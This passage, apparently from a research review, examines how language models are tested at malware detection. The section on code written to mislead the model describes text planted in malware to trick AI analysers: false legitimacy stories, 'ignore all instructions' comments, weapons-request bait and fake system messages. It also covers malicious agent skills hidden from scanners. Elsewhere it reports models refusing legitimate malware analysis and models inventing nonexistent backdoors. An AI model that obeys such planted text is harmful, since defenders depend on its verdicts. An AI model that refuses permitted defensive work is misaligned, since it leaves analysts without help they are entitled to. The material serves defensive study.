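The sample is also too small to support GPT-4.1's near-perfect score. A model that wrongly flagged none of 93 benign files could still have a false-positive rate of about 3 per cent. The benign files were unusually short. The median malicious package had 36 lines, so the researchers chose the shortest benign packages with at least 20 lines. None had more than 260 lines, while the median in the collection they came from was 288.

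With long files, models miss malicious code more often than they wrongly flag benign code. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5 nano on 512 npm files of more than 25,000 tokens, 166 of them malicious. The models wrongly flagged at most 1.2 per cent of the benign files but missed between 28 and 40 per cent of the malicious ones. Many of the files were too long for the models to read, and the researchers counted unread files as benign because nobody could check them all by hand at the scale of a whole registry.

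Their software shortens a file before the model receives it, by unscrambling disguised code and removing parts unrelated to sensitive operations. On its most thorough setting, the models could analyse nearly every file and missed 16 to 22 per cent of the malicious ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash had described one scrambled file as "likely a legitimate commercial library", but once the software decoded the file, the model recognised that the code sent licence details and system information to an outside address. The miss rate therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the model itself.

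### Sandbox logs and compiled files

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro sandbox logs of Windows programs. They first removed fields that could have given the answer away, such as antivirus verdicts and ATT&CK labels. Gemini recognised 96.2 per cent of 500 malicious programs but wrongly flagged 8.8 per cent of 500 benign ones as malicious.

One of these false alarms occurred partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings, which Gemini flagged as suspicious. The team wrote an automatic rule to detect this behaviour and found that it matched 158 of 7,006 benign programs. They then had Gemini write nearly 14,000 rules from known malware and kept the 8,648 that matched no benign program in the reference set and passed some technical checks. The finished system combines these rules with a conventional classifier and uses Gemini only when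 the two disagree. It caught 96.4 per cent of malware and wrongly flagged 0.03 per cent of benign files.

In Project Ire, a Microsoft prototype from August 2025, an agent receives only the file and chooses its own tools, including decompilers and sandboxes. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports two tests. On public Windows drivers (programs that let Windows control hardware), 98 per cent of the files the agent flagged were malicious (precision), and it caught 83 per cent of the malware (recall). On nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify and that were awaiting expert review, precision was 89 per cent, but recall fell to 26 per cent.

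The driver test covers a mixture of known good and known bad files, while the harder test shows what the agent adds after existing tools have handled all the files they can. The agent was also the first reverse engineer at Microsoft, human or machine, to make a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking a particular APT sample.

### Why good detectors raise so many false alarms

Precision depends on how common malware is among the files. Suppose a company scans 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. A model that catches 90 per cent of malware finds 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 benign files, it raises 999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are correct, a precision of 8.3 per cent. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, the same model would have a precision of about 99 per cent.

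The same calculation can be applied to the published rates.

| Detector | Malicious files caught, of 100 | Benign files flagged, of 99,900 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the example | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro reading sandbox logs | 96 | 8,791 | 1.1% |
| Project Ire, at its rates on hard files | 26 | 3,996 | 0.6% |
| Trident's combined system | 96 | 30 | 76% |

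The Project Ire row is probably too pessimistic for ordinary files, because Microsoft measured those rates on files that its other tools had already failed to classify. Project Ire's false-positive rate on these files was 4 per cent. Together with the published precision and recall, this implies that just over half of them were malicious, which is why precision could reach 89 per cent.

Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI has about 73 benign packages for every malicious one, but they tested at roughly 10 to 1 to save computing costs. For the model in the example, precision would be 90 per cent at their ratio and 55 per cent at PyPI's. Testers should therefore report recall and the false-positive rate, so readers can work out the precision for their own mix of files. Testers also need many more benign samples than most studies use, since a few hundred can't distinguish a false-positive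 rate of 0.03 per cent from one of 0.3 per cent.

### Explaining behaviour and mapping it to techniques

A model can give a correct verdict with a wrong explanation. Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) tested models' explanations separately in *CyberSOCEval*, a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike. They ran Windows malware in a sandbox, had a Llama model draft multiple-choice questions about the logs, and had experts check and edit every question. A model got credit for a question only if it chose all the correct options and no others.

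The models answered between 23 and 34 per cent of the 609 questions correctly, compared with 0.63 per cent for random guessing. Models that reason at length before answering did not gain as much as they do in mathematics and coding. All the models predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform. Partial credit would have raised the scores, because a model that found three of four correct options scored nothing on that question.

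CyberSOCEval can't show whether a model can tell malware from benign code, because every sample is malware. It also doesn't cleanly test whether a model can map behaviour to ATT&CK, because a simplified sample log that the team published already lists ATT&CK identifiers, and a second part of the benchmark mixes mapping with other questions about threat reports. That part has 588 questions on 45 reports. The models got 43 to 53 per cent right when they saw the reports as page images, and 5 to 10 percentage points more when they received the text.

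Ryan and colleagues measured how performance falls as the labels become more specific. They tested 13 models on 370 malicious packages. Experts had marked the harmful lines and labelled them using 47 types of indicator, grouped into seven broad categories. The models averaged an F1 of 69 per cent for the categories and 48 per cent for the indicators. Only 0.3 per cent of responses got the full list right.

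Models did best on indicators visible in the code, such as a command that starts another program. They often missed indicators that require outside knowledge. For instance, an analyst has to know which packages are popular to notice that a package's name imitates one of them. Some of these failures stem from the limited information the models were given, and a model with access to download statistics might avoid them.

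Emulation plans could be a better test of ATT&CK mapping, because each Caldera ability already has a technique number. Testers could run a plan, give the model the logs without the numbers, and compare its answers with those in the plan. They would first have to confirm that each step took effect, since a failed step may leave nothing in the logs to recognise.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) presents SRE-Bench, a benchmark that uses a practical task instead of questions. Its malware section has four imitation programs that run only in a sandbox and do no real harm. Each simulates six kinds of behaviour, including ransomware and command-and-control traffic. The agent has to understand the compiled program well enough to write a clean-up tool, which earns one point for each behaviour it removes without damaging harmless data.

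| Model | Average malware score, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.19 |

These scores cover only runs that produced a result the testers could grade. The strict marking probably contributes to the low scores, because a tool that damages even one existing harmless file loses every point. Protection against analysis also lowered scores, but by very different amounts. Across the whole benchmark, Fable 5.1's average fell from 5.33 on one unprotected version of the programs to 0.32 when the researchers added layers of protection, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.10 points.

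In a separate test without safety filters or a spending limit, GPT-6 Astra fully solved an average of 88.0 per cent of the binaries (compiled programs) per attempt. Given four attempts, it solved 99.2 per cent at least once. An analyst would benefit less from the extra attempts, because identifying the correct one required the benchmark's private grader. For 69 binaries, GPT-6 Astra produced both correct and incorrect solutions.

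### Hidden backdoors in legitimate programs

An attacker who tampers with a trusted program may change a few lines among thousands of harmless functions. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) built BinaryAudit, described in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, to test whether AI agents can find such changes. They added backdoors to open-source network software, such as a web server, and compiled it. The agent received the compiled program and free reverse-engineering tools. In most tasks it had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor, so it could not score just by guessing that a backdoor was present.

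The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49 per cent of these tasks, although the researchers had made little effort to hide the backdoors. In some failures, the model found the backdoor but misjudged it. In one program, Opus 4.6 found the function containing the backdoor and saw that it ran system commands, but decided that this was a normal feature. It never checked the source of the commands, which was a message that any attacker could send.

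Models also reported backdoors in 28 per cent of the tests on clean programs. Gemini 3 Pro described a backdoor in a server's handling of its command-line settings, citing details that did not exist in the source code. Grabowski and colleagues argue that a practical detector needs a false-positive rate below 0.001 per cent, or one false alarm per 100,000 files.

Rankings can hide this problem. In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the company's later comparison of 26 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49 per cent of the backdoors with a false-positive rate of 17 per cent. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its extra-high reasoning setting, found 46 per cent with no false positives, which makes it much more useful to a security team. However, the benchmark has only 33 tasks, so the false-positive rates are based on a small number of clean programs.

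The choice of tasks also affects the overall pass rate. In Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.5*, Claude Opus 4.5 has a pass rate of 58 per cent but found only 37 per cent of the backdoors. The pass rate also counts clean programs and simple exercises in using the tools.

### Choosing samples and labels

Known malware is convenient for tests because experts have already studied it, but a model may have read their analysis in training. Spence and colleagues measured how much familiarity can help. They took a public file-compression program, changed about 200 lines, and asked two models to work out its format from eight compiled versions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved all eight for about $2 to $3 each. On a large compression program the researchers had written themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of the eight and GPT-5.5 solved three, at more than $24 each. A small private program was as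 easy as the public one, so a good test needs code that is both unfamiliar and realistically large.

One remedy is to test on samples that appeared after the model's training data ends. *MalTotal* (2026) compared the detection system's performance on malicious packages from before May 2024 and on 260 released after January 2025, and found it only marginally better on the older ones. Saul and colleagues had tested on malware from 2019 and 2020, so they repeated part of their work with samples first seen in 2026. Their rules caught 93.9 per cent of the new malware, compared with 94.2 per cent of the old.

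These results suggest, but don't prove, that memory contributes little to verdicts. Saul and colleagues tested the rules that Gemini wrote, not its own verdicts. They could not collect new benign programs, partly because copyright often prevents people from sharing them, so the check doesn't measure false alarms on recent software. A new sample may also be a light revision of an old one, and every new model needs a new set of samples.

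Emulated samples avoid much of this difficulty because testers who write the malicious code themselves know what it does and can keep it private. This takes a lot of work, though. SRE-Bench took more than 5,000 hours of expert work for 19 programs. Having a model write the samples would take less expert time, but could leave signs of which samples are malicious. Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security, interviewed in Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, points to tidy comments and uniform log messages as signs of a model's work. If only the malicious samples had these features, a model could pass by recognising the style, so the testers would need to produce the benign samples in the same way.

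A single antivirus scan is not enough to label real malware, because Zhu and colleagues found that engines disagree and change their verdicts. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues accepted packages that human reviewers or a public database had confirmed as malicious. They also removed duplicates from the same campaign, which could have let a model score many times for recognising one campaign. Expert labels are better but not perfect. Microsoft says it has no easy way to standardise how its analysts classify threats, and no automatic check can prove a verdict right.

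The source of the samples also matters. In Project Ire's driver test, the malicious files came from a public list of drivers that attackers have used, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. A model might learn to recognise Microsoft's official drivers without understanding what the others do.

Benign samples are often too easy to classify because researchers pick ordinary, readable programs. Legitimate software can look suspicious. Companies scramble code to protect it from copying, and Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe a harmless package that a model flagged because it contained other code in encoded form. A test needs cases like these, as well as administration scripts and security tools.

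*LatentTriad* (2026) includes a simple design for such a test, using skills (add-on packages for AI agents). It has 57 skills in each of four groups: innocent-looking and benign, innocent-looking and malicious, suspicious-looking and benign, and suspicious-looking and malicious. A model that judged only by appearance would get half of the 228 right.

Even a good set of this kind covers only code that hides its purpose from any reader, so testers need separate samples of malicious code that contains text addressed to the model.

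### When the model refuses to analyse malware

Defenders have to handle malicious code to understand it, and safety training can make models refuse to help them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security terms, and malware analysis was among the tasks they refused most. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) attribute such refusals to rules that ban broad topics. They propose that developers weigh what a reply adds to an attack against its value to defenders.

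A ban on a topic can also have unexpected effects. GPT-6 Astra gave gradable results for only 181 of SRE-Bench's 262 binaries, largely because it refused on safety grounds. None of the 64 game binaries or 6 firmware binaries produced a gradable result, so at least 53 of the 64 malware binaries must have produced one. The safeguards apparently obstructed the analysis of games more than the analysis of malware.

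As in Vals AI's tests of Fable 5, the score depends on how the testers count refusals. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 149 of the 262 binaries, or 57 per cent, but 82 per cent of those the testers could grade. In Trident's test of Gemini, the provider's content filter blocked three of the 1,000 logs, all from malware. Counting those blocks as malicious verdicts would have raised recall from 96.2 to 96.8 per cent. Counting them that way suits a system that sends blocked files to a person, but if the system lets them through, they should count as misses.

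### What human reviewers add

Ryan and colleagues recommend using models for triage, where the model flags suspicious packages and a person decides whether they are malicious. The false-positive rate determines the reviewers' workload. If each review took 10 minutes, the 1,089 alarms in the base-rate example would take about 180 hours, and Trident's 126 would take 21. Nobody would review malicious files that the model missed, so a team that relies on triage should also have people check a random sample of the files the model passed as benign.

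Reviewers work faster if they can see the evidence. Project Ire records how it reached each conclusion, and a separate tool compares its claims with that record and with statements from experts. In one published case, the agent correctly identified a program that disables antivirus software but mistook one of its functions for a defence against analysis. The tool marked that claim as unsupported. Kaye's team uses AI to summarise data and give initial answers, but a person confirms every conclusion before sharing it.

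People make mistakes too. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, says in Help Net Security's *Project Ire* that the agent contradicted a human expert in several cases and was right. An evaluation of the combined system should therefore compare analysts alone, the model alone, and analysts working with the model on the same files. It should include cases in which the model gives a wrong but plausible explanation, as Opus 4.6 did when it dismissed the backdoor. A reviewer who read only that explanation would probably have accepted it, but tracing the command back to its source could have revealed the mistake.

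## Testing recognition when the code is written to mislead the model

A model that analyses a suspicious file receives the analyst's question and the file's contents in one input. It cannot reliably tell the two apart, so it may mistake a sentence that an attacker wrote into the file for an instruction from the analyst. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. When an attacker adds text to malicious code to mislead a language model that analyses it, Cisco Talos calls this AI-analysis evasion.

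An attacker can add misleading text with almost no effort, because a computer skips comments when it runs a script and never executes unused text stored in a compiled program. Automated tools still extract this text and pass it to the model, so a model that does well on ordinary malware may fail on the same malware with a few added lines.

### Evasion text in real malware

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the practice in four malware families, which Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Talos collected 84 distinct samples of them between January 2025 and July 2026.

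FRUITSHELL, the earliest, is a simple PowerShell script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a two-line comment, meant for AI systems, that falsely describes the script as harmless arithmetic. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four attackers. Some were simple, while others were part of an advanced collection. Help Net Security reports that Talos traced one evasion text back to a named red-team instructor. The text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild.

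This copying helps adversary emulation because testers can use text that real attackers have used, as they would any other documented procedure. However, a comment this widely copied may well be in the training data of newer models, so a model that resists it could still be misled by a new one.

In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of runs. The typical technique presumably did worse, and Fetterman describes the effect as inconsistent. Applying the figure to another system would require knowing which models and prompts produced it, and how often the same models misjudged the same samples without the misleading text. If they already got 20 per cent wrong, the text would account for only about 15 of the 35 percentage points.

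### False evidence of legitimacy

Evasion text can mislead a model without giving it an order. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added a false but coherent description to compiled malware, presenting the program as part of a legitimate security product. They didn't change the executable code, so the suspicious features remained visible, but the description gave the model an innocent explanation for them.

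The team took 50 malicious Windows programs from a public malware collection. Software extracted structured facts from each file, such as its readable text and the system functions it used. A model then classified the file as benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the 50 original files as malicious, and the team tested all three models on those 35. It also tested 40 malicious Linux programs with an adapted story.

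| Model | Windows: judged benign | Windows: any verdict below malicious | Linux: judged benign | Linux: any verdict below malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

When the team replaced the story with direct commands, Gemini did not change its verdict to benign for any of the 35 files. Testers who tried only direct commands would have concluded that the model was safe. Three simpler versions of the story led Gemini to label between 40.0 and 82.9 per cent of the files benign, depending on the wording. The Linux results were probably weaker because much Linux malware targets small connected devices, and a security product is a less convincing explanation for that code.

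A downgrade from malicious to suspicious can still help an attacker, because analysts often work through the most serious verdicts first. But the figures for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 may overstate this effect, since the team selected the files by Gemini's original verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro might have rated some of them suspicious even before anyone changed them. The study's confidence scores include nine files that GPT-5.5 Pro rated suspicious both before and after the change. If all nine are among the 35, the story changed at most 16 of its verdicts, not 25.

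The comparison is also weak evidence of how the companies' current models perform. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and is older than the other two. The team ran each model on each file only once, so the results include some random variation. When the team later repeated the Gemini test, Gemini classified 29 files as benign instead of 30.

False evidence in code can also distort a model's explanation without changing its verdict. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave wrong names to the variables in two harmless JavaScript programs, scrambled the code and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to restore it. The restored code kept the wrong names in all 13 baseline runs. Yet in 15 of 17 runs on one of the programs, the model's comments described the operations correctly, so it had evidently worked out what the code did. An analyst who searched the restored code by name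 would still have been misled. One author designed and scored the tests, and both programs were short, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

### Samples that provoke a refusal

Some attackers try to stop the model from giving any verdict. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a file from the Shai-Hulud malware campaign, which spreads through npm packages. The file begins with text that resembles a request for forbidden weapons information, and the malicious code follows.

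Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models. Claude refused in every mode he tried. Gemini refused through its programming interface but identified the malware in its chatbot, while ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen flagged both the planted text and the hidden code. When a model refused, partial replies showed that it had begun to identify the malware before a safety filter replaced its answer. Filters can behave differently in two products built on the same model, so a chatbot test is poor evidence about an automated scanner. Cohen reports on only one file and doesn't say how many times he ran each test, so his results show that the trick can work but not how often.

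Guzmán Lorenzo got a different result. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed inert text, including weapons-related strings, in all seven of his tests, but refused when the code contained functions that resembled malware. It refused none of five requests to restore a harmless program, but all five when the request had a security framing. The two studies used different text, models and settings, so they don't contradict each other. They suggest that testers should keep the analyst's question the same throughout and use the wording that their own system uses.

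SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt in Mac malware that the company links with high confidence to North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired access and full disks, apparently to make an analysis agent give up. SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and didn't measure the messages' effect on any model, so a tester would still have to find out whether they work.

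### Agent skills that change after installation

A scanner can also miss an attack because it never examines the harmful part. The skills that AI agents install can contain plain-language instructions as well as scripts. A skill usually runs with the agent's access to the user's files and passwords, so attackers have started to publish malicious skills. One campaign, ClawHavoc, placed more than 300 of them on a single marketplace.

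*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight scanners that check skills before installation. Most look for known patterns, and some use a language model to judge the skill. The team disguised 1,613 malicious skills from a public marketplace in two ways. One method rewrote the visible signs of an attack, and the other hid the harmful part from the scanner until an agent used the skill.

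After the team hid the harmful part, each scanner passed more than 90 per cent of the skills it had originally flagged. Rewriting alone got more than 80 per cent past six of the eight scanners. The team tested the two scanners that rely most on a language model on only 100 skills, to save computing costs. It also counted a disguised skill as still harmful if its key strings survived, so these rates may include skills that no longer worked.

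A scanner that reads a skill's package before use can't check instructions that the skill can create while it runs. Every scanner the team surveyed also left some folders or file types unread, and a better model wouldn't solve either problem.

The team's tool, SkillDetonate, runs the skill in a sandbox with a real agent. It replaces sensitive files with marked decoys, tracks the marked data, and raises an alarm if that data goes to an unapproved address or the skill writes where it shouldn't. If the skill produces new instructions, the tool gives those to the agent too. The team compared SkillDetonate with a Cisco scanner and with a general agent that it only asked whether each skill was malicious.

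| Detector | Original malicious skills caught | Caught after rewriting | Caught after hiding | Hidden benign skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 64.0% | 5.3% | 24% | 30% |
| General agent | 55.3% | 52.0% | 78.7% | 38% |
| SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 0% |

The general agent's apparent improvement when Ji and colleagues hid the harmful part was a reaction to the packaging. The agent also flagged 38 per cent of harmless skills packed in the same way, but none of them in their original form. Without the harmless versions, the team could not have told whether the agent was recognising harmful code or reacting to the packaging.

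SkillDetonate caught 89.3 per cent of skills disguised by another research group's method, and an average of 87.3 per cent of a separate set of real malicious skills. Most of its misses occurred because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out, leaving no harmful behaviour to detect. SkillDetonate can therefore miss an attack that would work on a less cautious agent. It takes about 153 seconds per check, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner, which makes it acceptable for checking a skill before installation but too slow for scanning every file on a network.

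### A paired test

To isolate the effect of misleading text, testers need the same program with and without it. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a benchmark built this way from harmless, purpose-written programs. Each program has a clean version, a control version with benign additions and an adversarial version, and all three pass the same checks on their behaviour. A team that tests malware recognition can adapt this design.

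1. **Choose the samples.** Use known malware and suspicious-looking benign programs, as in an ordinary recognition test. Some of the benign programs should contain truthful descriptions of themselves or ordinary notes for AI coding assistants.
2. **Make three versions of each sample.** One has no added text, one has neutral text of the same length in the same place, and one has the misleading text. If the text came from real malware, the clean version is the attacker's file with the text removed.
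3. **Run all the versions in a sandbox** to confirm that they behave alike. The ALIBI team relied on the way it had made its changes and did not check this separately.
4. **Give every version to several models**, with the system's normal prompt and a fixed set of permitted verdicts. Each model needs its own baseline.
5. **Repeat each run and count changed verdicts.** Record refusals, confidence and wrong explanations separately.

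The fixed verdicts matter because replies can otherwise be hard to compare. In Santos-Grueiro's exploratory study, only 1,778 of 5,760 pairs of replies could be compared, largely because many replies didn't make clear whether the model had accepted the false claim. Repeated runs on one program add little independent evidence, as with Anthropic's ten replies per request.

Suppose a team tests one model on 100 malicious samples and gets these imaginary results:

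| Verdict | No added text | Neutral text | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 88 | 60 |
| Benign | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| No answer | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The model missed 40 of the 100 samples that contained misleading text, but 40 per cent would overstate the attacker's success rate, because the model had already missed 10 of the samples without any text. The team should measure the rate on the 90 samples that the model originally caught. If it missed 33 of these with the misleading text (22 judged benign and 11 with no answer) and 6 with neutral text, the rates are 36.7 and 6.7 per cent. The content of the misleading text therefore accounts for about 30 percentage points, and the rest comes from random variation or from adding any text at all.

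(The model also caught 3 samples with the misleading text that it had missed without it, which is why the total is 60 and not 57. Comparing only the totals would have hidden those changes.)

As with the logs that the provider's filter blocked in Trident's test, the number of malicious files that get past the scanner depends on how it handles files the model gave no answer on. It misses 40 if it lets those files through and 28 if it sends them to a person. The team would then repeat the exercise with its benign samples to learn whether the model flags them because of the descriptions in their code.

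### Defences and how well they held

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to trust the file. ALIBI tested a prompt that described all text in a file as attacker-controlled and required the model to verify any claim the file made about itself. On the same 35 files, Gemini gave 29 benign verdicts without the prompt and 15 with it. Fourteen files lost their benign verdict when the prompt was added, and none gained one. If the prompt had no effect, each of those 14 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 14 going in the same direction would be 2 × 0.5¹⁴, or about 1 in 8,000.

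Even with this improvement, 42.9 per cent of the files still passed as benign. The test also included no benign programs, so it couldn't show whether the prompt simply made the model suspicious of everything. Such a prompt could raise many false alarms, because genuine security products describe themselves in much the same terms as the false story. In one of Guzmán Lorenzo's tests, telling the model to check every name, or warning it that the names might be hostile, left the wrong names in place in all 12 runs. Asking it to write a fresh version of the program cut the rate at which wrong names remained to 20 per cent on one program and to zero on the other.

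Controls outside the model did better than instructions in Santos-Grueiro's experiments. Some text in the test programs tried to make the model request an unsafe action from its analysis tools. Other text repeated a false claim in several places where different tools would find it, so that the copies looked like independent confirmation.

| Defence | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Present the file's text to the model only as data | 35 unsafe requests in 40 cases | 15 in 40 |
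| Check each tool request against fixed permissions, outside the model | 15 unsafe requests | None authorised, and all 40 legitimate requests allowed |
| Count findings that share one origin only once | 23 of 40 false claims accepted | None accepted, and all 40 true claims kept |

The last two rows are encouraging because the controls blocked the attacks without blocking legitimate work. In a further test with three standard analysis tools, counting findings by origin reduced the accepted false claims from 32 of 32 to none. But the programs were synthetic, and the software had a complete record of where each finding came from. A security team with older tools may not have that record, and without it the control can't group findings that share an origin.

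A related defence would check a program's claims against evidence that the attacker can't easily forge, such as the digital signature of the company the program names. The ALIBI paper recommends this but does not build or test it.

Searching for the evasion text also helps. Fetterman argues that the text must always be readable and is therefore always detectable, and Cohen advises treating any attempt to influence the analyser as a warning sign. That advice is sound for a comment that tells an AI system to stop reading, but weaker against an invented product description, which is equally readable but looks like the text in thousands of legitimate programs. Santos-Grueiro also cites a study in which attacks got past both a pattern filter and a trained classifier.

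A scanner should record a model's refusal as an unfinished analysis and send the file to a sandbox, a conventional scanner or a person. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis of similar malware which found that ordinary pattern rules and behavioural checks still work on it. Conventional scanners can also miss altered files, though. In the ALIBI study, Windows Defender detected 39 of the original Windows files but missed 10 of those after the change, probably because the added section altered the features it matches. A system that combines a model with a conventional scanner should therefore be tested as a whole in the paired test, since one change to a file can weaken both parts.

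## Judging what a score supports and what to publish

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, by Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda of Cisco, argues that a completed hacking task is not direct evidence of risk. Many studies treat it as if it were.

### From capability to risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda divide a risk assessment into three parts: naming a concrete way to misuse a model, estimating how often attackers will do it, and estimating the harm. A benchmark covers the first part. It also covers some of the second, because attackers are more likely to use a reliable model, but it doesn't measure other reasons they might use a model, such as lower costs, more victims at once, less need for expertise or a better chance of evading defences. It also doesn't measure the harm, which depends on who the attackers are and whether the model makes new kinds of attack possible.

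Language models write fluent phishing emails cheaply, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another organisation's count of phishing fell sharply when a provider of free domain names closed. Writing the emails was therefore probably not what limited attackers, although slow adoption of the models would also fit these figures.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also sent chat models 100 neutrally worded requests for help with small attack tasks. This is probably the Robust Intelligence test that Splunk describes, so the two accounts should not count as separate evidence. The models complied with most requests, but the researchers rated the risk as only moderate because a chat assistant mainly speeds up known techniques for people who already have some skill.

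They discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so broad testing provides an early warning. They agree that any risk framework will be incomplete but reply that researchers still have to choose what to work on first. An early warning also needs a threshold. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) recommends a score of 0.6 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as the threshold for uplift. Justifying such a threshold requires some estimate of the harm that the score implies.

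Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to make that estimate. Swanda is a co-author. Their model multiplies four factors:

Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is $1 million a year. A model that doubles the chance of success raises it to $2 million. If the model also lets each attacker make five times as many attempts, the harm rises to $10 million. If no attacker uses the model, the harm stays at $1 million, whatever the model's benchmark score.

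Murray and colleagues split nine kinds of attack into ATT&CK steps and estimated how benchmark scores would change each factor. Nine human experts worked on one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to act as five different experts, produced estimates at a larger scale. The best AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. At that time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of Cybench, below the 0.6 threshold.

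The estimates are too uncertain to settle where a threshold belongs. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the added risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. The experts disagreed most about the number of attackers and the damage, neither of which a benchmark measures. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

Records of real misuse now give better evidence on adoption. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware and 54 for lateral movement. The share Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. Better detection may explain some of that rise, and the sample includes only accounts with enough detail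 to analyse.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). One espionage group received the maximum score of 100 after using 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. The group stood out because its scaffold let the model link the steps by itself. A benchmark that counts the techniques a model can perform may therefore miss what makes an attacker dangerous.

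Evidence of harm is more anecdotal. Anthropic describes a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Nobody knows how many customers' data the same person would have taken without the agents.

Attackers' use of AI also changed quickly during 2026. In September, Google had not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets and named the cost of models and computing as a main barrier, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November, Google reported the first framework it had seen attackers use to find and exploit vulnerabilities without human direction, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. The attackers mostly used existing methods. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors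 using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says they still go after known, unfixed flaws, but faster and on a larger scale.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's distinction between capability and risk still holds, but their moderate risk rating applied to chat assistants and doesn't carry over to agents. They warned that cheap, openly available automation would raise the risk considerably, and Google and Anthropic now report attackers using open-source agent frameworks. Linder and colleagues also point out that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, so an average success rate is a poor guide to the worst outcome.

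### Reading small samples

A second set of 90 BypassGym runs would probably not give exactly 71 passes again. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval suits small samples and rates near 0 or 100 per cent. For an observed rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96, its two ends are:

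(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| BypassGym result | Passes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 71 of 90 | 69% to 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 17 of 18 | 74% to 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 of 18 | 55% to 91% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 10 of 18 | 34% to 75% |
| All five models, one payload on Bitdefender | 0 of 5 | 0% to 43% |

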